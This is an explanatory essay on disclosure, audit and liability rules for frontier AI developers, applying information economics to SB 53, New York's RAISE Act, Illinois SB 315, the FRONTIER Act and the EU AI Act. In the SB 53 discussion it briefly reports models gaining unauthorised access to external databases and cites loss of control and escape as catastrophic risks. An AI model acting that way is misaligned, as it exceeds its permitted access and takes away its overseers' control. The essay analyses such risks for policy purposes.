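# Disclosure and audit rules for AI developers whose safety effort regulators cannot observe

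## The information problem and the rules written for it

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the largest general-purpose AI models. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois passed laws requiring these companies to document how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious accidents. Illinois will also require the larger ones to hire outside auditors. But the public most wants developers to put in safety effort, the costly work of making their models and operations safe, including thorough testing. A regulator can read documents and inspect some of this work, but it cannot see how hard the developer tried.

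Information economics studies dealings in which one side knows more than the other. Standard examples are a driver whose insurer cannot observe how carefully they drive, and an electricity company that knows its own costs better than the commission that sets its prices. The theory describes when the better-informed side gains by being careful and truthful, and when it gains more by only appearing to be.

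### One developer, three weeks before release

A hypothetical developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue plans to release a model in three weeks. Its staff have tested whether the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The model scored low, and the developer is about to publish a summary that includes this result.

The developer knows that its testers asked for four weeks and got nine days. It knows that they prompted the model in only a few ways and never tried retraining it to answer more fully, which can reveal abilities that plain prompts miss. It also knows how much another month of testing would cost in lost sales and what the testers say informally about the result.

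A developer could prove part of its safety effort if it wanted to. Its test logs are dated, and its bills for computing time show roughly how much testing it did. An outside laboratory could run the same tests on the same model and compare the scores.

The regulator sees only the developer's summary of its safety tests. If the summary reports a low score for dangerous capabilities, the regulator cannot tell whether the model is harmless or is dangerous but was not tested thoroughly, because a careful developer and a hurried one can publish the same summary. The regulator also has to guess how long the tests ran, what the testers left out and what a delay would have cost.

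Economists would call the nine days a case of **hidden effort**, or moral hazard, because the developer chooses how careful to be and the regulator cannot see the choice. **Hidden type**, or adverse selection, is a fact about itself that the developer already knows and the regulator does not, such as whether it trained its model on a great deal of virology or almost none. The distinction matters because a rule can change how careful a developer is, but once a model has been trained, a rule can at best get the developer to reveal what went into it or to act on that knowledge.

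**Verifiable evidence** is evidence that its holder can withhold but cannot fake. The model is one example, since anyone with access can rerun a test on it. The sentence "we tested the model rigorously" is not verifiable evidence, because a developer can write it just as easily when it is false.

Under an **incentive-compatible rule**, the behaviour the regulator wants is also the developer's most profitable choice. Suppose the release earns the developer $300 million if it tests for the full four weeks and $320 million if it skimps on testing and launches early. Without a rule, the developer gains $20 million by skimping. If a rule costs a skimping developer $10 million on average, through fines, forced delays or lost customers, skimping still earns more, at $310 million. If the average cost is $30 million, skimping earns only $290 million, so full testing is more profitable. In general,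 the rule is incentive-compatible when L, the loss a skimping developer expects from the rule, is at least as large as G, the gain from skimping.

The **participation constraint** is the condition that a developer does at least as well under the rule as it would by leaving the rule's reach. Suppose our developer would have $250 million if it withdrew from the state. If audits and paperwork cost every developer $15 million, a careful one earns $285 million and stays. If they cost $60 million, it would earn $240 million by staying, so it leaves, and the regulator learns nothing more from it. Careful and careless developers bear the same cost, so it doesn't affect whether testing is more profitable than skimping. A state could therefore add paperwork until companies left without making any of them more careful.

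The constraint is easy to see in voluntary schemes, because a developer can refuse to join. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking frontier developers to submit models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the administration also imposed export controls that month, forcing Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted the controls at the end of June. Whether or not anyone intended a connection, a developer thinking of refusing review now has to allow for the chance of similar controls, which makes refusing less profitable and joining easier to accept.

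### Unobservable, expensive to observe, impossible to prove

"The regulator cannot see it" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

Inspections cannot reveal some facts, such as what a test would have found if someone had run it, or whether an engineer read a transcript closely. Rules can address such facts only through their consequences, for instance by making the developer pay for harm.

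Audits can reveal many more facts about a developer's safety effort. An auditor with access to logs and staff could find out how many days the testers had, how many runs they threw away, and whether the safeguards in the released model match the published description. This takes skilled people and weeks of work, so a regulator has to choose what to audit and how often.

A regulator can also observe a fact without being able to prove it in court, which may be the most awkward case for AI. Suppose an employee shows California's attorney general the messages about the nine days, and the attorney general concludes that the testing was careless. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. To win, the attorney general would have to persuade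 a judge that nobody could reasonably call nine days of testing "rigorous", in a field where experts have not settled how much testing is enough. A missed deadline is much easier to prove, because the attorney general only has to show the dates.

Legislators can make facts easier to prove. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer that redacts part of a published document to keep the full version for five years. The law also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report dangers or violations to the attorney general. If such an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. These rules make it more likely that documents and witnesses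 will exist if a case comes up, though they don't let the state observe the testing itself.

### SB 53 and "trust but verify"

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It was the first American law of its kind. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a note by the law firm Goodwin, gives the law's start date as 1 January 2026.

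The approach is called "trust but verify" and comes from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Ziosi (2026) explains the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing such laws. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in the wrong practices, but waiting leaves people unprotected. California therefore has companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies get powers to check what the companies say, and legislators can use the evidence when they write the next law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, also defends mandated transparency as the right starting point, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

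SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. It applies to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework that states how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

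The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer will treat a capability as dangerous, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds, but it must comply with the framework it wrote and publish a justification within 30 days if it makes a material change.

A large developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

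SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check any of this. A developer must describe how it uses third parties, but a short description could comply if it is truthful. Verification depends on incident reports, employees who come forward and the attorney general, who alone can sue. The chapter sets fines only for large developers, although smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, including the ban on misleading statements.

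The final amendments weakened the bill. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with confidential summaries, and narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

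That last change has the odd result that theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if they lead to death or bodily injury. Ziosi mentions models that have gained unauthorised access to external databases. On a plain reading, a developer whose model did this without injuring anyone would have nothing to report, unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

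### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it through bill S.8828. The amended version is close to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing a core template of definitions, thresholds and structure. New York's differs by giving developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days and setting a higher fine for repeat violations. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

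Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028 and the rest of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must register with the state's emergency management agency and report incidents to both that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells software to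 governments.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as the step from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that the processes work. That is the right direction, but the description slightly overstates the change. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what its framework and the law require. If our developer's framework promised nine days of testing, then testing for nine days would pass the audit.

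Illinois also planned for a federal law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state agency must designate federal requirements that are equivalent to or stricter than its own. Developers can then satisfy the matching Illinois duties by meeting the federal ones. SB 53 has a similar provision, but only for incident reports.

### The FRONTIER Act and the voluntary measures

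The federal law that might serve that role is still a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; US House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. It groups developers by size and assigns each group a different checker.

A developer counts as "large" if, over 36 months, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would publish a framework and hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. The auditor would see unredacted records, interview staff and report on any material departures from the framework. Neither side could hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

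A "very large" developer is one that took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Besides being audited, it would hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to assess AI developers. The IVO would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. A compliance audit report, by contrast, goes first to the developer, which then passes on a redacted copy.

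The IVO would also have a much harder question to answer than the auditor. It would judge whether the framework, and everything the developer does under it, is adequate to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could disagree widely about that balance, so an IVO might be convinced that a developer falls short and still have trouble proving it to a court. The bill partly avoids this difficulty by letting the Secretary of Commerce act first. If the Secretary preliminarily determines that there is an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order could follow for renewable periods of 90 days.

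The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million per violation of its transparency and reporting rules and count each day as a new violation, so a 90-day breach could cost up to $90 million. SB 53 has no daily multiplier. This bill also drops the injury condition from its definition of a critical safety incident, so developers would have to report a stolen model or a loss of control even if no one was hurt. Its rule on false statements is weaker than California's because it covers only those that a developer makes knowingly, and only in the report that accompanies a release.

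Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Instead, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

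The largest change concerns the states. The July text would bar them from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the subjects of the three state laws. The outline Trahan published on 19 November would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text had not been released. Bills that have not passed lapse when the Congress ends in early January, so the new Democratic majorities may have to introduce a new one. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI favours the audit part of the bill without endorsing the whole.

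The White House has relied on requests that developers can legally decline. The June executive order told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what frontier models can do, and a voluntary accord followed on 29 September 2026.

A few state measures focus on auditors and certifiers more than on developers. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Accounts of what happened to the bill conflict. An August 2026 essay described it as dead, but according to later news reports, Newsom signed it on 9 September. California's AB 1405, also from 2025, would have set up a public register of AI auditors. Connecticut is piloting independent verification organizations (IVOs).

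### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies to smaller models than the American laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine providers that breach them.

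The Act says little about how to do any of this, and a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the detail. Developers that sign it write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. Signing is a convenient way to show compliance with the Act. A developer that refuses, as Meta did, must still meet the Act's legal duties and find its own way to show that it does. The participation constraint works differently here than it does for the White House order, because a developer can avoid the Act's duties only by giving up the European market.

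### The rules side by side

| Rule | What the developer must reveal | To whom | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; risk assessments and results at release; summaries of internal-use risk; incidents within 15 days | The public; Office of Emergency Services for internal-use risk and incidents | No required audit; attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
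| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in California; incidents within 72 hours | The public; office in the Department of Financial Services | No required audit; attorney general enforces | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California, plus audit results; incidents within 72 hours | The public; emergency management agency; attorney general | Independent auditor, yearly | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
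| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026 text) | Much as in California, plus audit and IVO reports; incidents within 72 hours | The public; Commerce Department | Independent auditor, yearly; licensed IVO for the very largest | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order | Not enacted; most duties one year after enactment |
| White House order, June 2026 | The model itself, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Federal agencies | The agencies, with classified tests | None; voluntary | June 2026 |
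| EU AI Act, with Code of Practice | Technical documentation and serious incidents; under the Code, a framework and a report on each model | AI Office | AI Office; independent evaluators under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; fines 2 August 2026 |

The 24-hour limit for emergencies also applies in all three states and in the bill. Whether any of these sums is large enough to change what a developer does depends on how often someone catches a violation, and no statute sets that rate.

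### Effort, results and paperwork

Most of these duties involve paperwork that our developer could complete without testing anything. A transparency report under SB 53 must give the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the company. Illinois requires much the same information, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that developers can put it in the system card, the descriptive document that many of them already publish with a model. Registration statements and annual reviews of the framework are also paperwork of this kind.

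The safety framework is also paperwork, but it is more useful. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation, so the framework can give a court a standard it would otherwise lack. If a developer promises four weeks of testing for biological weapons and does nine days, the attorney general can prove the breach from the logs, but can prove very little if the developer promised only "appropriate" testing. The developer chooses the wording and can change it the next year.

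Other duties reveal results. Summaries of risk assessments show how a model scored, quarterly summaries do the same for internal use, and incident reports show what went wrong. Incident reports are the hardest to misrepresent, since an injury or a theft may become known in other ways. But they arrive late, and under California's definitions mostly after someone is hurt. Test results arrive in time but are only indirect evidence of effort. A high danger score is fairly informative because a developer has little reason to invent one, but a low score could come from either a safe model or brief, half-hearted testing.

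Few duties reveal how much effort a developer puts into safety. SB 53 requires a developer to state how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, which is a weak sign of effort. Employees can reveal a great deal, but only if they choose to come forward. The audits in Illinois and in the federal bill are the main attempt to examine the work directly. An auditor who can read the records and question the staff can discover, for example, that the testers had nine days when the framework promised four weeks. Among the American measures, only the federal bill's IVO assessment would also cover whether four weeks was enough.

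## Hidden safety effort and the limits of liability

A regulator that cannot see safety effort could instead make the developer pay for whatever harm its models do. If the developer always paid the full cost of the harm, it would weigh the risks about as the public would, and the regulator would not have to measure how much testing it did. But a developer can only pay what it owns, and a catastrophe of the kind SB 53 describes could cost far more.

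### A $10 million temptation

Suppose safety effort costs a developer $40 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. A catastrophe would do $50 billion of harm. These numbers are made up, and nobody can measure a 1% yearly risk of something that has never happened, but they illustrate the incentives.

Suppose the developer could pay for all the harm. Without effort, it expects to pay 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion a year. With effort, it expects to pay $500 million. It would therefore spend $40 million on effort to save $500 million.

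Suppose the developer owns only $3 billion. Under **limited liability**, nobody can make it pay more than that, however large the harm. It expects to pay $60 million a year in liability without safety effort and $30 million with it. Effort still costs $40 million but saves only $30 million, so the developer gains $10 million a year by skimping. This private gain from skimping, after the liability it expects to pay, is its **temptation**. To make effort more profitable, a rule has to cost a skimping developer at least $10 million a year more than it costs a careful one.

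In general, the temptation T is

T = c − (p₀ − p₁) × min(h, y)

where c is the yearly cost of effort, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a catastrophe without and with effort, h is the harm, and y is the most the developer can pay. The term min(h, y) means whichever of the two is smaller. Skimping pays when T is positive.

| Harm | Most the developer can pay | Expected harm that effort prevents | Damages that effort saves the developer | Temptation |
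|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $3 billion | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $50 billion | $3 billion | $500 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| $50 billion | $4 billion | $500 million | $40 million | zero |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million | −$460 million |
| $500 billion | $3 billion | $5 billion | $30 million | $10 million |

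A developer with $3 billion has the same incentive to skimp on safety whether the harm is $50 billion or $500 billion, although the public would lose ten times as much. When the harm is only $2 billion, skimping is also the right choice for society, because $40 million of effort would prevent just $20 million of expected harm. The result also depends on how much the effort reduces the risk. If the same $40 million cut the risk to 0.5%, it would lower the $3 billion developer's expected liability by $45 million a year, and liability alone would be enough to motivate the effort.

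### What ten quiet years reveal

To remove the temptation, the regulator needs to base rewards and penalties on something besides catastrophes. Under the **informativeness principle**, which the economist Bengt Holmström set out in 1979, they should depend on any signal that adds information about effort to what the other signals already provide. The regulator can test a signal by comparing how likely a careful developer and a skimping one are to produce each reading. If the ratio of those two probabilities is the same for every reading, the signal is useless.

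Holmström proved that extra signals help when people dislike risk, because an employer with better signals can motivate them while exposing them to less luck. Extra signals help with our developer for a different reason. They let the regulator impose penalties small enough for the developer to pay.

A year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that a developer is careful. A careful developer gets through a year safely 99% of the time, and one that skimps on safety does so 98% of the time. Ten safe years are therefore only (0.99/0.98)^10, or about 1.1, times as likely with a careful developer as with one that skimps. A regulator that started with even odds would be about 53% sure after those ten years that the developer was careful.

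Near-misses, such as a safeguard failure that someone repairs in time, give the regulator more information. Suppose they happen in 10% of years at a careful developer and 20% at one that skimps on safety. Ten years without a near-miss would then favour the view that the developer is careful by (0.90/0.80)^10, or about 3.2 to 1, and make the regulator 76% sure of it. The regulator would need about 116 years without a catastrophe to become equally sure.

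Skimping on safety doubles the chance of both near-misses and catastrophes, so one near-miss is as strong a sign of skimping as one catastrophe. But near-misses happen ten times as often, and the developer can afford to pay for them. A charge of $100 million for each year with a near-miss would cost a careful developer an average of $10 million a year and a skimping one $20 million, a difference that exactly offsets the gain from skimping. To get the same result by charging only for catastrophes, the regulator would have to collect another $1 billion from a company that had already lost everything.

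The charge gives the developer a reason to hide near-misses or to neglect safety work that doesn't affect near-misses. Facts outside the developer's control can also help regulators judge its safety effort. If thieves attack every developer in the same year, a break-in that year is weaker evidence of poor security than one in a calm year.

By Holmström's standard, California's legislature discarded useful evidence when it narrowed SB 53's incident reports, because the state will now miss most near-misses.

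### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" when it cannot pay all that a court orders it to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) assumes that such a party can make an accident less likely by taking care, that care is costly, that the party knows the odds, and that it can lose no more than its assets. The party will then treat any liability larger than its assets as a penalty equal to them. His example is an electric utility with $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant, which could cause billions of dollars in losses.

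The utility may spend too little on safety, like the developer with $3 billion. It may also build a plant whose costs to society exceed its benefits. Suppose the developer earns $300 million a year before safety costs and damages. Even if it is careful, its safety effort and the expected harm total $540 million a year, so society benefits from the business only if customers and others gain at least $240 million more than they pay. The developer has no financial reason to consider whether they gain that much, because it expects to pay only $60 million in damages if it skimps on safety.

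The $10 million temptation assumes **strict liability**, under which a developer pays whenever its model causes the harm. Under a **negligence rule**, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell found that negligence gives a judgment-proof party a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care removes its liability altogether instead of only making an accident less likely. In the running example, a careful developer would pay $40 million for effort and no damages, while a skimping one would expect to pay $60 million in damages, so effort would save an expected $20 million.

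That advantage depends on courts being able to tell, after the catastrophe, whether the developer was careful or skimped on safety. Suppose courts would find a skimping developer negligent 80% of the time and wrongly find a careful one negligent 10% of the time. Skimping then costs $48 million and care costs $43 million, so care is still cheaper. If courts catch only 70% of skimping developers, skimping costs $42 million and becomes the cheaper choice. Courts may catch fewer than 70%, because there is no agreed standard for how much testing is enough.

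A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, reverses the ranking when care costs money, as it does here. Shavell had assumed that care takes effort but leaves the party's assets intact. If a developer spends $40 million on safety and then has a catastrophe, it has $40 million less to lose, so strict liability encourages care slightly more than his model implies. But in the running example this lowers the temptation by only $0.4 million, and negligence still works better.

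Shavell considered several remedies and found a flaw in each. Investors or a parent company could share the liability, which works if they have money at stake and can control the developer's actions. For our developer, another $1 billion from an investor or parent company would be enough if they could insist on careful testing. Prison sentences might deter executives who would risk the company's assets, but they are costly to impose. The state could let only companies with at least $4 billion train frontier models, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements may exclude parties who ought to be allowed. Compulsory insurance encourages developers to take care only if insurers can observe how much care they take.

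The remaining remedy is to regulate safety directly.

### Combining liability with regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) named four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing the harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue that party, and what each system costs to run.

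Liability usually has the advantage on knowledge, because it leaves decisions to the developer, who knows its own model better than a regulator does. But a government agency with classified information may know better than any developer which steps in making a weapon have stopped terrorists so far. Liability also costs less to run, since courts need to act only after a harm, while inspectors must be paid every year. But there are so few frontier developers that inspection would have to be very expensive to outweigh the benefit of preventing $500 million a year in harm from just one of them.

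Inability to pay and the chance of escaping suit both favour regulation over liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) formally models these factors and differences in knowledge, but not running costs. Each party knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how harm varies across parties, so it must set one standard for everyone. If one developer's AI model could do $1 billion of harm and another's $99 billion, a standard suited to the average makes the safer developer spend $40 million to prevent $10 million of expected harm, and requires too little of the more dangerous one.

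Combining regulation and liability often works better than using either alone. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous parties to exceed it. But if parties could pay for only a small part of the harm, or would seldom face a lawsuit, liability pushes nobody past the standard, so it adds nothing to regulation. Our $3 billion developer is such a party, since liability alone does not lead it to make any safety effort.

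Shavell's assumption that a party must meet the standard before it may operate is the premise that fits AI worst. A regulator could enforce a requirement for four weeks of testing, because testing leaves records, but would find it much harder to enforce a requirement that the testers try their best. Regulation can therefore replace liability for the visible part of safety effort but leaves the hidden part roughly unchanged.

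The same difficulty affects an encouraging result about AI. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that chooses how novel an algorithm to build, where more novelty means more uncertainty about the harm to others. The developer can release the algorithm to everyone at once or first try it on a small group, which reveals the harm exactly. Requiring approval before release is not enough, because the developer still builds something too novel. Full liability produces the best outcome for society. Liability limited to the developer's revenue does not do so alone, but it does when combined with a compulsory trial, provided a trial is worth holding.

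The combination works because a developer that has seen the results knows what it will owe. If the damages would use up its revenue, it would gain nothing from a release and withdraws the algorithm. A trial of a frontier model would reveal much less. A few thousand ordinary users might never include the one person who wants to make a weapon, and a developer that fears a bad result can run the trial half-heartedly. Guerreiro and colleagues' argument for compulsory testing is good, but it depends on tests that the developer cannot weaken without detection.

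### Lawsuits, wealth and reputation in AI

Even a developer with plenty of money escapes liability if nobody can connect it to the harm. In Shavell's model, the party expects to pay its share of the harm multiplied by q, the chance that a victim sues. If q also covers the chance of winning, the formula becomes

T = c − q × (p₀ − p₁) × min(h, y)

The temptation of our $3 billion developer rises from $10 million to $25 million when q is one half. A value that low seems quite possible for AI. Someone who used a model to make a pathogen may also have used textbooks and other models, and has a strong reason to delete the conversations. If the developer published the model's weights, it may have no logs of how anyone used it. The victims would also have to persuade a court that the attacker would have failed without the model.

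In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan object that economists had treated defendants who escape liability and defendants who cannot pay as the same problem. The difference matters because higher damages can help only with escape. If a rich developer faces a one-in-four chance of being held liable, a court could restore its incentive by awarding four times the harm. The same award would not change our developer's incentive, because it cannot pay more than $3 billion.

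A tax on risk could make up for some of the lawsuits that victims would not bring. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, recommends using one only for that purpose, because taxation requires the state to work out the expected harm. If the state cannot observe safety effort, it would have to charge careful developers the same tax as those who skimp on safety. The tax might discourage a business too dangerous to be worth running, but it would not make any developer more careful.

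Very rich developers are the clearest exception to the argument about inability to pay. Google's parent company, Alphabet, could pay $50 billion in full. Under the running example's costs and risks, safety effort would be worth its cost to such a company as long as it had at least an 8% chance of being held liable. Even a small chance of having to pay that much can be a strong incentive, so rules designed for a $3 billion company may be unnecessary for one this large. A pandemic that killed millions of people would exceed even Alphabet's means, but Alphabet would still have far more to lose than the smaller company.

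Damage to a developer's reputation adds to the penalty. If a catastrophe would cost our developer $1 billion in future business on top of the $3 billion that a court could take, effort would save it $40 million a year and the temptation to skip it would disappear. But the owners of a bankrupt developer lose the company to its creditors anyway, so the loss of its reputation is a further penalty only to the extent that the reputation had value to the owners that creditors cannot recover. Customers also have to know whom to blame, so the difficulty of tracing harm weakens the reputational penalty as well as liability.

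A high company value can also increase the gain from skimping on safety. Suppose investors value a developer at $300 billion and a catastrophe would wipe that out. Effort that cuts the yearly risk by one percentage point then saves the owners an expected $3 billion a year. But if thorough testing delays a release and lets a rival take the lead, it might cost the company 2% of its value, or $6 billion. For the leading developers, the cost of delay is probably much larger than the testers' salaries, and the $40 million in the example doesn't include it.

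A harm that ends the firm also limits how much any later penalty can matter. A developer that is likely to fail anyway has little left to protect. If our developer has a 50% chance of being worthless before any court could collect, effort saves it $15 million in expected damages, and the temptation is again $25 million. In the worst cases, such as a model that escapes control and does damage on a national scale, there may be no working court to collect anything. The developer's staff might take care because they would suffer in such a disaster too, but they would bear only a tiny part of the harm.

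### When customers pay for safety

Companies will buy and supply some AI safety without regulation. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled how much. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which use it to cut their costs. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies lose reputation or face penalties after such accidents, while the provider suffers no direct loss.

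The provider moves first by choosing how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains with it over the access fee, adds safety training of its own, and decides how much to sell. More training data makes accidents rarer, but each addition helps less than the last. The provider's data also suits each firm's work less well than the firm's own data. The provider has a reason to invest because it can charge firms a higher fee for a safer model.

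Tsoy found that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. Each firm hopes to win sales from its rivals by lowering its accident costs, but when all of them invest, the gains largely cancel out. The AI model's provider may invest too little, because it gets only part of the value it creates. The firms would be willing to pay jointly for a safer model, but each negotiates alone. Overinvestment here is judged by profit, and Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

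Safety rules for the provider can have less effect than expected, because firms reduce their own safety effort when the provider does more. Suppose each firm wants a total of 100 units of safety. If the provider supplies 50, the firm adds 50. If a regulator makes the provider supply 80, the firm adds only 20, and customers are no safer. The rule increases safety only if it requires more than 100 units from the provider.

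A rule on the finished product works more directly. If it requires 120 units in total, the firms and the provider must reach that total together, and in the model the provider never responds by investing less. Neither kind of rule reduces total safety, whereas weak regulation could do so in an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari. But if either rule is too strict, it violates the participation constraint, so the firms stop using the provider's AI model or the provider leaves the market.

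Tsoy's model assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks, so it cannot show whether regulating the provider, as laws like SB 53 do, is the right approach. It does help explain why markets would neglect the risks those laws cover. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes about refunds, since the mistakes lose it customers. It has almost no reason to pay for a model that is less useful to someone making a biological weapon, because it would bear almost none of the harm. In Tsoy's model, if accidents cost the firms nothing, neither the firms nor the provider invests extra in safety. Fines for accidents would raise that cost, but after a catastrophe our developer could still pay only $3 billion.

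## Hidden differences between developers and menus of regulatory tracks

A rule also has to suit developers that differ in ways the regulator cannot see. One may have kept good test records for years, while a rival may have poor records and a model that its own staff suspect can provide dangerous information about viruses. Rules strict enough for the rival burden the careful developer for little benefit, but lighter rules let the rival release a dangerous model.

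Suppose a regulator oversees one careful and one careless developer. It can delay a release by six weeks, which costs the developer $30 million. Outside researchers use the time to find faults, which prevents $100 million of expected harm from the careless developer's model but only $5 million from the careful one's. Delaying both releases therefore gains society $70 million on the careless developer and loses $25 million on the careful one. Delaying only the careless developer would avoid that loss, but the regulator can't identify that developer by asking, because both will say they are careful.

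### Two tracks

The regulator can instead offer a **screening menu**, a set of regulatory tracks that gives each type of developer a reason to pick the one meant for it. One track is the six-week delay. On the other, auditors get deep access to the developer's logs, staff and models, and the developer can release its model as soon as it passes. Passing would cost the careful developer $10 million and the careless one $60 million, because the careless one would have to reconstruct records and repeat tests.

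| Track | Cost to the careful developer | Cost to the careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-access audit, then immediate release | $10 million | $60 million |
| Six-week delay, no audit | $30 million | $30 million |

The careful developer picks the audit and the careless one picks the delay. Society gains $60 million, compared with $45 million when the regulator delays both, and the regulator learns from their choices which developer is careful.

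The two developers choose different tracks when the delay costs between $10 million and $60 million. Below $10 million both would take the delay, and above $60 million both would take the audit. The participation constraint narrows this range. If each developer earns $300 million before the cost of its track and would have $250 million if it left the state, the careless one leaves when the delay costs more than $50 million.

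It isn't always bad if both developers choose the audit. If the careless developer spends its $60 million on repeating tests and fixing what they find, it has become careful, which is a better outcome than identifying it as careless. This could easily happen with the leading developers, since losing six weeks in a close race may cost them far more than $60 million.

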